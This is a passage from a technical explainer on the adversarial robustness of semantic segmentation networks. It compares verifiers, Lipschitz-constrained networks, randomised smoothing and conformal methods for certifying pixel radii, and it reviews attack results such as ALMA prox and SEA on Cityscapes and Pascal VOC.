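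It also helps to test the program on a linear model, where the formula gives the exact radius, and to compare several attacks on the real network. Halmosi and colleagues used ten attacks on 22 segmentation models trained to resist them, and no attack was best in every case.

### Published figures are indirect

A literature search found no study that measures the smallest L-infinity perturbation separately for individual pixels in semantic segmentation. Cheng and colleagues defined the measure but reported no values. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) minimises the L-infinity norm of a perturbation that misclassifies a chosen share of all the pixels. That norm is an upper bound on the minimum for each pixel whose class changes, and may be far above the minimum for many of them.

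*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* labels each pixel as robust, nonrobust or unknown, but only for a fixed set of perturbations. In one test on a lung image, the set allowed changes of up to 5 grey levels at only 1% or 6% of the input pixels. A pixel labelled robust may still change class when the whole image can vary, so the label doesn't give a lower bound on the pixel's radius.

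## How can it be proved that no smaller perturbation changes the pixel?

A proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the pixel's class must cover infinitely many perturbations, so a search can't provide one. The size the proof covers is called a certificate, and it is a lower bound on the pixel's robustness radius. If a search finds a perturbation that changes the class, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound. The radius must lie between the two bounds.

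### Closing in on the radius from both sides

Suppose a search finds a perturbation of 0.8 grey levels that changes the kerb pixel's class. We can then use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation in a given set changes the class. We run it at smaller sizes and search again at any size where it gives no answer.

| Size tried (grey levels) | Verifier | Search | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
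| 0.8 | not run | class changed | 0 to 0.8 |
| 0.4 | proof | not needed | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.6 | no answer | nothing found | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| 0.5 | proof | not needed | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| 0.7 | no answer | class changed | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The attempt at 0.6 doesn't narrow the bracket, because neither program gave a conclusive result at that size. The radius could be above or below 0.6.

Brackets make it possible to compare the radii of different pixels, which upper bounds alone do not. A second pixel with a bracket of 0.9 to 1.3 certainly has a larger radius than the kerb pixel. A third with a bracket of 0.6 to 1.0 may or may not, because its bracket overlaps the kerb pixel's.

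The lower and upper bounds must be for the same network and the same norm. The limits on valid pixel values matter more for the search, because a search that ignores them may return an array that isn't a valid image, and the norm of that perturbation isn't an upper bound. A verifier that ignores the limits also covers some impossible images, so its lower bound still holds but may be smaller than necessary.

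### Bounding the scores over the whole box

Verifiers based on solvers or reachability work on the original network and can certify robustness to L-infinity perturbations directly. They start with the box of all perturbations up to size ε and compute bounds on the network's scores over that box. If these bounds show that the pixel's predicted class scores higher than every other class throughout the box, no perturbation up to size ε can change the pixel's class.

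For example, suppose a pixel has two classes and depends on two input values, which change by a and b grey levels. Its road score is always 3, and its sidewalk score is

ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b).

ReLU, a common step in neural networks, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without a perturbation, the sidewalk score is 0, so the network predicts road.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each quantity. Both a + b and a − b lie between −2ε and 2ε, so each ReLU returns at most 2ε and the sidewalk score is at most 4ε. This is below 3 whenever ε is below 0.75. The 4ε bound is higher than necessary because the two terms can't both reach 2ε at once. The sum a + b reaches it only when b is ε, and the difference a − b only when b is −ε.

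A tighter method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it. For inputs z between −2ε and 2ε, the line z/2 + ε works. Adding the two lines gives

(a + b)/2 + ε + (a − b)/2 + ε = a + 2ε,

which is at most 3ε. The effects of b cancel, and the certificate rises to 1.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so there are four cases, in which the sidewalk score is 2a, a + b, a − b or 0. None of these can exceed 2ε, so no perturbation smaller than 1.5 grey levels changes the class. Raising the first value by slightly more than 1.5 does change it, so the radius is exactly 1.5.

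| Method | Highest possible sidewalk score | Certified up to |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4ε | 0.75 |
| Straight lines | 3ε | 1.0 |
| All four cases | 2ε | 1.5 |

Splitting soon produces too many cases to check, because every ReLU whose input can have either sign doubles the number. A thousand of them give about 10³⁰¹ cases. Branch-and-bound methods therefore split one ReLU at a time and drop a case as soon as the straight-line bounds prove that the pixel's class can't change in it. With enough time and memory they can find the exact answer, but if they stop early the result may be inconclusive.

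It also helps to bound the margin between two class scores instead of bounding each score separately. If the road score is 3 + h and the sidewalk score is 2 + h, with h between 0 and 2, the scores range from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4. These ranges overlap, even though road always leads by exactly 1. The pixel test in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* compares separate score ranges, so it can label a pixel unknown even when its class never changes.

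### What verifiers have proved for segmentation

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of verification for segmentation. The method passes a set of possible images through the network layer by layer. It finds the exact range of a ReLU's input within this set by solving linear programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints. The relaxed version solves only a share of these programs, chosen by the user, and accepts looser bounds for the rest. Tran and colleagues found that networks with average pooling, transposed convolutions (a way of enlarging a coarse grid) and few ReLU layers could be accurate, more robust and easier to verify.

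In *Benchmark*, Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023) reused five of these networks and added three. Three segment single handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the other five segment several digits in images of 64 × 84 pixels. The results cover only the three single-digit networks, on 100 random images. The perturbations darkened between one and five bright pixels by up to one grey level. On average, the verifier proved more than 99.98% of the output pixels robust, which leaves about one unproved pixel for every ten images.

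This result is much weaker than an L-infinity certificate of one grey level. The test covered only perturbations that darken at most five of the 784 input pixels. A perturbation that slightly changes every input pixel could still change the class of an output pixel that passed this test.

In *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, Stuart and Duggirala (2025) verified a larger network, a U-Net that finds kidneys in three-dimensional scans. It has about 460,000 ReLU operations, and its input and output are grids of 32 × 32 × 32 voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. The method describes a set of scans as a fixed scan plus adjustable patterns, each of which adds one dimension to the set. A full L-infinity box would need 32,768 patterns, one per voxel, but the tests started with at most 50.

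The table shows some results for one scan. A voxel is unstable if the method couldn't determine its class, and changed if the method proved that it has a different class for every scan in the set.

| Perturbation | Starting dimensions | Unstable or changed voxels | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken voxels above 240 | 1 | 1 | 44 minutes |
| Darken voxels above 180 | 6 | 6 | 4 hours 22 minutes |
| Alter a small patch | 3 | 29 | 17 hours 38 minutes |
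| Darken voxels above 128 | 50 | 42 | 35 hours 20 minutes |
| Alter a larger patch | 5 | no result | stopped after a week |

The method proved that about 99.9% of the 32,768 voxels kept their class, leaving 42 that were unstable or changed. However, most of the voxels are background, and the changed voxels amounted to about a quarter of the kidney's size.

These proofs don't give L-infinity certificates either. In the darkening tests, at the smallest setting, a voxel with an intensity of 200 could take only nearly black values, between 0 and 1, so the set didn't include the original scan. A proof about such a set can show how the network handles missing bright tissue, but it can't bound the smallest change to the original scan that would alter a voxel's class.

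These tools run out of memory on larger networks. NNV's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for the verification toolbox that Tran and colleagues used, shows how to set up a full L-infinity box of 0.005 around a 64 × 84 image of digits. But it reports that NNV's exact and approximate methods and another leading verifier all ran out of memory on segmentation networks with 5.5 million to 65.9 million parameters.

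### Networks with a limit on how fast scores change

A certificate is much cheaper if the network's design already limits how fast its scores can change. Let f(x) be the list of all its scores for image x. The network has a Lipschitz constant of L in the L2 norm if

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L × ‖δ‖₂

for every image x and perturbation δ. As explained earlier, closing a margin of m at one pixel takes a score change with an L2 norm of at least m/√2, or an L-infinity norm of at least m/2. A perturbation of size ‖δ‖₂ can move the scores by at most L × ‖δ‖₂, so

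L2 radius ≥ m/(√2 × L).

Similarly, if L∞ is the constant that relates the largest score change to the largest input change, then

L-infinity radius ≥ m/(2 × L∞).

The runner-up class gives the minimum in both formulas. Unlike in the linear examples, the same constant applies to every class, so the class with the smallest margin has the smallest bound.

Finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. In an ordinary network, this product can be too large to be useful. Massena and colleagues constrain each linear layer to have an L2 constant of 1, which keeps the product at 1. Their network resembles DeepLabV3, a convolutional design. They leave out attention, which transformers depend on, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

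A layer with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in L2 can have a larger constant in L-infinity. For example, the layer that maps (x, y) to (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y) rotates its input, so its L2 constant is 1, but its L-infinity constant is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Multiplying the constants of ten such layers gives 1 in L2 and about 29 in L-infinity. A margin of 1.4 therefore gives a certificate of 0.99 in L2 but 0.024 in L-infinity.

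In this small example, converting the L2 certificate gives a better result, 0.7, but the loss from conversion grows with the square root of the number of inputs. A direct L-infinity certificate of useful size needs layers that limit the L-infinity constant. The 2021 work on L-inf-dist neurons did this for classifiers, but Massena and colleagues built and tested their segmentation networks only in L2.

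They compared their method with SegCertify, the smoothing method described below, on 1,024 × 1,024 Cityscapes images. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to keep the correct class. SegCertify ran on a different network, without the Lipschitz constraint, and on 100 images instead of the whole test set.

| L2 size | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Forward passes | Time per image |
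|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.80% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.34% | 1 | about 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63 s |

The 81.80% figure accounts for one perturbation having to split its budget among all the pixels it changes, so some pixels count as safe even though their individual certified radii are below 0.1. The share of pixels with a certified radius of at least 0.1 can't be higher than 81.80% and is probably lower. SegCertify's 83.13% counts pixels individually, so comparing the two figures makes the Lipschitz network look better than it would on a single-pixel measure.

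Speed is the clearer advantage. Once the network has produced its scores, each pixel's certificate takes one subtraction and one division. Massena and colleagues also ran SegCertify with one of their Lipschitz networks on 128 × 128 pixel pet photographs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each image to give a better certificate than the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower.

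The guarantee is deterministic and covers every perturbation of the network itself. But it only applies to networks built this way, and Massena and colleagues acknowledge that these have difficulty matching the best smoothed networks when there is plenty of computing time. The bound also becomes looser for larger perturbations. In attacks on 500 pet photographs, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under the strongest attack widened with perturbation size.

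### Smoothing with random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any network, but the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the network rather than the original. The smoothed version adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the original network on each, and returns the most frequent class. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) extended this method from classification to segmentation.

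Suppose the original network labels the kerb pixel as road in a share p of noisy copies of the image, with p above one half. Adding a perturbation of L2 size s moves the centre of the noise by s. We don't know which noisy images the network labels as road, so we have to assume the arrangement in which that label loses the most probability when the centre moves. In that arrangement, a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation separates the images labelled as road from the rest.

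Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The flat boundary must lie at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original centre, because that is where a share p of the noise falls on the road side. After the shift, the boundary is closer by s, and the share of road becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

Road keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which requires s to be less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p). This limit is the certified L2 radius. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 when p is 75% and 0.41 when p is 95%.

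We can't run the network on every possible noisy copy, so we estimate p from a sample. We should first use a separate small sample to choose which class to test. If all copies in a sample of 100 agree, we can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.933, because a smaller p would produce such agreement less than once in a thousand times. For a pixel chosen in advance, this gives a radius of 0.25 × 1.5, or about 0.375. The radius grows slowly as copies are added, reaching about 0.62 when 1,000 copies all agree.

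### Why SegCertify gives many pixels the same radius

Certifying a whole image this way is harder because a small error rate adds up over two million pixels. If each certificate had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a full-size Cityscapes image could contain about 2,100 wrong certificates. Estimating a separate radius for each pixel and accounting for all these chances of error would take far more samples.

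SegCertify, the algorithm of Fischer and colleagues, uses a simpler test for each pixel. The user chooses a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and the algorithm checks whether the most frequent class has a share above τ. Every pixel that passes gets the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(τ), even if its own share is much higher. The algorithm abstains on the other pixels, returning no class for them. If it could not abstain, one unstable pixel could prevent a useful certificate for the whole image.

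To control errors across the image, the algorithm gives each pixel a p-value, which is the probability of seeing at least that much agreement if the true share were only τ. If all n copies agree, the p-value is τⁿ. The Holm correction then sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, where N is the number of pixels and α is the acceptable chance of any error in the image. It stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With α = 0.001, there is a 99.9% chance that every certificate in the image is valid.

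This determines how many copies an image needs. For a full-size Cityscapes image, the smallest p-value must be below 0.001/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. With 300 copies, a pixel can pass only if τ is at most 0.931, even when all the copies agree on it. This matches an experiment by Fischer and colleagues with 300 copies, in which certified accuracy declined slowly as they raised τ to 0.92 and collapsed above that.

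The table shows their results on 100 Cityscapes images, which they shrank to a quarter of the original height and width before running the network. The certificates still apply to the full-size images. An ordinary network reached 93% pixel accuracy at quarter scale.

| σ | τ | Copies | L2 radius | Certified pixel accuracy | Abstained | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 70 s |
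| 0.25 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 229 s |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 500 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 230 s |

This output is of little use for ranking pixels by radius because it separates them into only two groups. One could use the same noisy copies to estimate a separate radius for each of a few chosen pixels, correcting only for that small number of tests.

### The original network may be much less stable

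A smoothing certificate bounds the radius of the smoothed model, not that of the original network. Suppose a network with one input predicts sidewalk in a strip 0.0005 wide that begins 0.001 away from the image, and road everywhere else. The original network's radius is 0.001. But noise with σ = 0.25 falls in the strip only about 0.08% of the time, so the network predicts road for almost every noisy input, and the smoothed model has a certified radius of about 0.79.

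An upper bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the smoothed model's prediction must therefore come from an attack on the smoothed model. If it came from an attack on the original network, the smoothed model's certified lower bound could exceed it, as it would here.

Deploying the smoothed model also differs from deploying the original network, because it takes many forward passes per image and the original network must work on very noisy images. A σ of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, so Fischer and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. At half scale, this training reduced pixel accuracy on Cityscapes from 96% to 89% even before smoothing.

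### Later forms of smoothing

Some later methods use more information about the network. LocalizedLP, for example, relies on the fact that distant parts of an image may have little effect on a pixel. Massena and colleagues report that it used 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image on a network similar to theirs.

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, November 2026) changes the shape of the noise. The method finds the 500 images in a dataset most similar to the one being tested, identifies the directions in which they vary, and adds noise only along those directions, with more noise where the variation is greater. The certified region is an ellipsoid that is longer in the directions of greater variation.

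SegCertify's test was used on a dataset of face images with a network that hadn't been retrained for noise. At a noise setting of 0.02, certified accuracy was 95.1%, compared with 94.3% for ordinary smoothing. At 0.5, it was 84.3%, compared with 26.9% for ordinary smoothing.

But the same setting certifies regions of different sizes, because the new method multiplies the setting by the variation among similar images. The ellipsoid also extends in at most 500 directions, far fewer than the number of input values in an image. A perturbation that points even slightly outside those directions isn't covered, however small it is, so the method gives no L2 or L-infinity radius. It suits changes that resemble the differences between real images, as Niazi and colleagues intended.

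### Guarantees for a random perturbation

Conformal methods can test the original network at a large scale, but their guarantee covers a randomly drawn perturbation rather than the worst case. The user chooses a set of perturbations, such as an L-infinity box, and a probability distribution over it. The method then measures the network's response to a sample of these perturbations and sets a limit that the response to a new draw from the same distribution will rarely exceed.

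Suppose we draw 1,000 perturbations from a distribution and record one pixel's margin after each. If the smallest margin is 0.3, we can say with about 99.996% confidence (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least 99% of all draws from that distribution have a margin of 0.3 or more. The 99% is called the coverage. The confidence accounts for the chance that the 1,000 draws were unrepresentative.

Whole images need more elaborate methods, because a simple box around millions of scores becomes very loose. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, train a small network to approximate the original. They compute the range of the small network's outputs with a deterministic verifier, then widen that range to cover most of the approximation errors. In one example, they use 200,000 samples to get 99.99% coverage with 99.9999%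 confidence.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* replaces the small network with a "clipping block", which needs no training. It encloses a sample of the original network's outputs in a convex shape, and again widens the result to allow for errors. This allows perturbations of the entire image, on which the earlier method's verifier ran out of time or memory.

These methods handle networks that deterministic verifiers can't. NNV's tutorial reports a run of 210 seconds on a Cityscapes network with 65.9 million parameters, at a coverage of 99%. It left less than 0.08% of the pixels uncertified, compared with 7% to 39% for SegCertify and 5% to 28% for AdaptiveCertify, both smoothing methods. However, the smoothing methods cover every perturbation up to their radius, so the lower figure is partly due to an easier problem.

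The difference can be very large for a pixel that depends on many inputs. Pixel B has an L-infinity radius of 0.025, although random noise rarely changes its class. If we draw each input's change independently and uniformly from a box of size 0.1, four times that radius, fewer than one draw in 10¹⁶ changes the class. A conformal test would almost certainly report that the pixel is stable at this size.

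No realistic number of samples would solve this. Even 99.99% coverage is not close to a certificate, because the remaining 0.01% of the distribution can contain all the perturbations that matter to an attacker. Conformal guarantees make more sense for random disturbances, such as sensor noise, provided that the chosen distribution describes them well.

### Direct L-infinity certificates and their scale

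| Method | Norm | Model covered | Guarantee | Scale reached in segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvers and reachability | L-infinity directly, among others | original network | every perturbation in the set | small digit images and a 32 × 32 × 32 scan, with few inputs free to change |
| Lipschitz networks | L2 so far; L-infinity needs its own constant | specially built network | every perturbation up to the certificate | 1,024 × 1,024 pixels in about 0.1 s |
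| Randomised smoothing | usually L2 | smoothed model | every perturbation up to the radius, with high confidence | 2,048 × 1,024 pixels in one to four minutes |
| Conformal methods | any chosen set, including an L-infinity box | original network | most random draws, with high confidence | 65.9 million parameters in 210 s |

Only solvers and reachability methods have certified the original network directly against L-infinity perturbations. Their published segmentation tests don't come close to covering a full L-infinity box around a street image. Conformal methods can sample from such a box, but they don't certify all of it.

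*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 30 sets of problems from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, which tested them on other tasks. First place went to α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. Second place went to Vibecheck, which its developers built over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

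The competition's overview does not list segmentation among its applications. Massena and colleagues note that the 2022 competition did include it, but only for simple networks with fewer than a million parameters. The 2026 problems include large classifiers, one with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The tools had an average of 20 minutes per problem, and they may not have been able to prove a result for every problem they had to attempt.

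Verifying one segmentation pixel is closer to these problems than verifying a whole segmentation map. For a Cityscapes network, the verifier needs to bound only the 18 margins at that pixel, and it can ignore inputs outside the pixel's receptive field. But a receptive field 404 pixels across still contains 489,648 input values, about three times as many as the large classifier has. A transformer that processes a crop of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has more than three million.

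Very precise claims also have to allow for rounding, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic while networks run with limited precision. The 2026 competition therefore put counterexamples in a separate category if the network's outputs met the conditions only to within 0.0001. The absolute weights in the kerb pixel's margin against sidewalk add up to 175, so an error of 0.0001 in the score corresponds to only about 0.00015 grey levels. Rounding can affect whether a verifier's answer counts as correct, but it would hardly change this pixel's bracket.

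## How do single-pixel values relate to attacks on the whole image?

Cheng and colleagues followed their definition for one pixel with a measure for the whole image. Let S be the set of pixels that the network classifies correctly in the unperturbed image, and let W(δ) be the set of pixels that it gets wrong when the input is x + δ. For a size limit Δ, the measure is

A(Δ) = the maximum of |S ∩ W(δ)| / |S| over all perturbations with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ Δ,

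where the vertical bars count pixels. This is the largest share of correctly classified pixels that a single perturbation of size Δ or less can make wrong. If a network gets 90 of 100 pixels right, and the worst perturbation makes 63 of those 90 wrong, the measure is 70%. The ten pixels that were wrong from the start don't count. The 2021 equations again omit the requirement that x + δ be a valid image, which we add here.

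Let F(Δ) be the share of pixels in S whose robustness radius is at most Δ. Then A(Δ) is at most F(Δ). Suppose an allowed perturbation δ makes a pixel in S wrong. The pixel was right before, so δ changed its class, and its radius is at most the size of δ, which is at most Δ. Every pixel in S that δ makes wrong is therefore counted in F(Δ). This holds for every allowed δ, including the worst one.

The reverse doesn't hold, because F lets each pixel have its own perturbation, whereas A requires one perturbation for all of them.

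### Pixels that need opposite changes

Suppose an image has a single input value, 0.5, and a network uses it to predict the classes of two output pixels, both correctly. Pixel 1 changes class when the value rises by 0.1 or more, and pixel 2 when it falls by 0.1 or more. Both radii are 0.1, so F(0.1) is 100%. But the value can't rise and fall at once, so no perturbation of any size changes both pixels, and A(0.1) is 50%.

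The gap can be much wider with more inputs. Twenty input values can rise or fall in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, one for each pixel in a 1,024 × 1,024 image. Each pixel could have a linear margin that a perturbation of size 0.1 reduces to zero only if it follows that pixel's own combination. Every pixel's radius would then be 0.1, but a perturbation of that size could change only one pixel.

At the other extreme, if two pixels depend on separate inputs, their smallest perturbations never conflict. We can combine them into one array, and its L-infinity norm is the larger of the two. If this held for every pair of pixels, A and F would be equal, apart from ties at the boundary. They would also be equal if all the pixels depended on the same inputs and needed the same changes. Real networks probably fall in between, since neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields but may respond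 to the same input in opposite ways.

Computing A or F exactly is impractical for a large network, but attacks and certificates bound both. Any joint perturbation of size Δ gives a lower bound on A, and therefore on F. Certifying individual pixels beyond Δ gives an upper bound on F, which also bounds A from above. For example, if an attack of size Δ makes 30% of the correct pixels wrong and a verifier certifies 45% of them against every perturbation of that size, both measures lie between 30% and 55%.

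### From a joint perturbation back to single pixels

When one perturbation changes the predicted class of many pixels, its size is an upper bound on the radius of each of them. Attack studies usually report how many pixels are wrong after the attack, but this count includes pixels that were already wrong and may have kept their class. If 95% of an image's pixels are right before the attack and 1% are right after it, at least 94% went from right to wrong, and only these are certain to have a radius no larger than the perturbation's size. Comparing the segmentations predicted before and after the attack would show whether the other pixels changed class.

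If a pixel keeps its class under a joint perturbation, that gives no information about its radius. The attack may have moved the inputs in a direction that was better for changing other pixels' classes, as in the example with one input value. A network can therefore keep much of its pixel accuracy under a strong joint attack even if most pixels have small radii.

### How ALMA prox works

Rony and colleagues designed their attack, ALMA prox, to find the smallest L-infinity perturbation that makes at least 99% of an image's labelled pixels wrong. They don't require 100%, because a segmentation that is wrong almost everywhere is already a failure. The attack repeats these steps 500 times:

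1. It computes one constraint per labelled pixel. This is the true class's lead over its best rival, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the kerb pixel is really road, its value is 1.4/5.2, or about 0.27. The value becomes negative when the pixel is wrong, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.
2. It sets aside the pixels that are hardest to change. It ignores none at first and 1% by the end, in line with the 99% target. Otherwise the attack would keep putting more weight on these pixels, which could make the perturbation larger.
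3. It combines the remaining constraints into one penalty, with a separate weight for each pixel. A weight can grow while its pixel stays right and shrink once the pixel is wrong. The penalty rises steeply for pixels that are still right but levels off for pixels that are clearly wrong, so there is little to gain from pushing those further. This is an augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to handle constraints in optimisation.
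4. It takes a gradient step that lowers the penalty, with a separate step size for each input value.
5. It takes a proximal step, which reduces the L-infinity norm by cutting the largest changes down to a common cap and also keeps the image valid. To find the best cap, it compares two candidates, discards a third of the remaining range and repeats. At most 29 rounds locate the cap to within 0.003 grey levels.

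A common factor also multiplies all the constraints. It rises by about 2% after each iteration in which fewer than 99% of the pixels are misclassified, and falls by about 2% otherwise.

Much of this method is needed because two million constraints apply to the same perturbation and can conflict. An attack on one pixel would have only one constraint, so it would need a single weight and would not have to set any constraints aside.

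### Results on Cityscapes

The table shows the median and average norm, in grey levels, of the perturbations that four attacks found. FMN and PDPGD are the single-decision attacks described earlier, which Rony and colleagues adapted to segmentation. DAG is an older segmentation attack that adds gradient steps until 99% of the pixels are misclassified, without minimizing the norm. The last network was trained with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training in which half of each batch consists of perturbed images.

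| Attack | DeepLabV3+ ResNet-50 | SegFormer MiT-B3 | DeepLabV3 with DDC-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA prox | 0.24 / 0.26 | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 1.01 |
| PDPGD | 1.06 / 2.82 | 1.39 / 3.05 | 43.61 / 58.10 |
| FMN | 1.97 / 96.57 | 1.08 / 6.42 | 37.54 / 128.67 |
| DAG, smaller steps | 5.95 / 9.39 | 8.59 / 53.65 | 17.02 / 81.30 |

Each failed attack counts as 255 grey levels, which is why some averages are far above the medians.

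On DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network, ALMA prox succeeded on every validation image using perturbations with a norm below 0.55 grey levels. DAG with larger steps needed 8 grey levels to succeed on about 75% of the images and 24 for 99%. Arnab and colleagues had earlier reported a mean intersection over union of around 50% at one grey level, but ALMA prox reduced it to 2.1% at 0.55.

DeepLabV3+ classified 96.4% of the labelled pixels correctly before the attack and at most 1% after it. At least 95.4% of the labelled pixels therefore went from right to wrong, which is about 99% of those that were right at the start. Each of these pixels has a radius below 0.55 grey levels. Across the validation set, both A and F are therefore between 99% and 100% at 0.55 grey levels, so conflicts between pixels hardly matter at that size. They could still matter at 0.1 grey levels, where no comparable figure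 exists.

The median for the DDC-AT network was 0.81 grey levels, so half of the images needed a perturbation no larger than that. On an image with this network's average accuracy of 95.0%, at least 94% of the labelled pixels would have a radius no larger than the perturbation. Image size may also have contributed to the higher median, because smaller inputs tend to require larger perturbations. This network processed images of 1,024 × 512 pixels, while the other two processed full-size images with four times as many input values.

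Rony and colleagues also ran a targeted version of the attack, in which each pixel had to take a prescribed class. For Cityscapes, they took the most common class at each position in the training images and smoothed the result into a plausible street layout. The median norm was 1.15 grey levels for DeepLabV3+ (almost five times the untargeted value), 0.65 for SegFormer and 3.64 for the DDC-AT network. If a pixel starts with a different class and reaches its prescribed one, the norm is an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that moves that pixel to that class.

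None of these perturbations produces a valid 8-bit image.

### The smallest perturbation for a share of the pixels

We can also fix the share of wrong pixels and minimise the size of the perturbation, whereas A fixes the size and maximises the damage. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* defines this minimum size for any chosen share. If all the pixels are right at the start, it can't be smaller than the corresponding percentile of the radii. For example, if ten pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, any perturbation that changes nine of them must have a size of at least 0.9. It may have to be larger if the pixels need conflicting changes.

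The same work describes a way to estimate this for several shares at once with little compute. Each attack aims to make 99% of pixels wrong, and the experimenter records the perturbation size and the share of wrong pixels it reached. If an attack reached 93%, it counts as a success at the 90% level, but its perturbation size counts as infinite at the 99% level. The estimates for 90% may be too high, because a search that aimed for 90% could have stopped at a smaller perturbation.

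Halmosi and colleagues plotted the results for 90% and 99% on Cityscapes and Pascal VOC. Normally trained models resisted the attacks only up to about 0.25 grey levels, and models trained with DDC-AT or the similar SegPGD-AT up to about 0.5. Halmosi and colleagues consider this difference practically insignificant because both values are below the colour resolution of the image. Some other models still resisted to some extent at about 16 grey levels.

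Using several attacks was important in these experiments. In the earlier manuscript, ALMA prox failed to reach 99% on a significant share of images for two networks trained with half of the images perturbed, one of them using DDC-AT. DAG, which is usually much weaker, was the most successful attack on both. The manuscript suggests that this kind of training produces misleading gradients that disrupt ALMA prox more than DAG.

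### Stronger attacks and robust training, 2023 to 2024

A fixed-size attack on a whole image can be largely wasted on pixels that are already misclassified. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, trace this to the cross-entropy loss. Its gradient is largest for the pixels that are most wrong, so they dominate each step, and correctly classified pixels may never change class. One of their remedies leaves misclassified pixels out of the loss. Another gives more weight to classes with few pixels, and a third replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, whose gradient fades as a pixel becomes more wrong. The problem doesn't arise when attacking a single pixel, because the search can stop as soon as that pixel's class changes.

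The SEA ensemble runs all three variants for 300 iterations each and keeps the most damaging result for each image. Each run starts at twice the perturbation size limit, drops to one and a half times the limit, and finishes at the limit. Reducing the size in stages helps because searches at a fixed size sometimes got stuck.

The table shows results on Pascal VOC. The last column is the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy, which is a lower bound on the share of initially correct pixels that the attack made wrong.

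| Training | Accuracy without attack | Size in grey levels | Accuracy under attack | Correct pixels made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 0.25 | 70.0% | at least 25% |
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 0.5 | 31.1% | at least 67% |
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 1 | 4.9% | at least 95% |
| DDC-AT | 92.8% | 2 | 0.2% | at least 99.8% |
| PIR-AT | 92.7% | 4 | 88.6% | at least 4% |
| PIR-AT | 92.7% | 8 | 71.7% | at least 23% |
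| PIR-AT | 92.7% | 12 | 28.1% | at least 70% |

PIR-AT, the training method Croce and colleagues propose, starts adversarial training from an image classifier that already resists attacks. After 50 passes through the data, with two attack steps per image, a network that started from an ordinary classifier kept 2.6% accuracy under attacks of up to 4 grey levels, while one that started from a robust classifier kept 86.7%. The first network needed about 300 passes to reach similar accuracy.

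In the PIR-AT rows, the network kept 71.7% accuracy under the strongest joint perturbation that the attack found, but some of the pixels that stayed correct may be easy to change one at a time. Between 23% and 100% of the initially correct pixels could have a radius of 8 grey levels or less, so we can't conclude that most pixels have radii above 8. Single-pixel searches would be more informative on such a network than on an ordinary one, where joint attacks already show that nearly all the radii are tiny.

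Halmosi and colleagues ran ten attacks, including several of the SEA attacks, with a perturbation limit of 8 grey levels. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, the result depended heavily on how many of the training images were perturbed.

| Training | Perturbed training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 93.08% | 0.00% |
| DDC-AT | half | 92.78% | 0.04% |
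| SegPGD-AT | half | 91.83% | 0.00% |
| SegPGD-AT | all | 84.04% | 68.76% |

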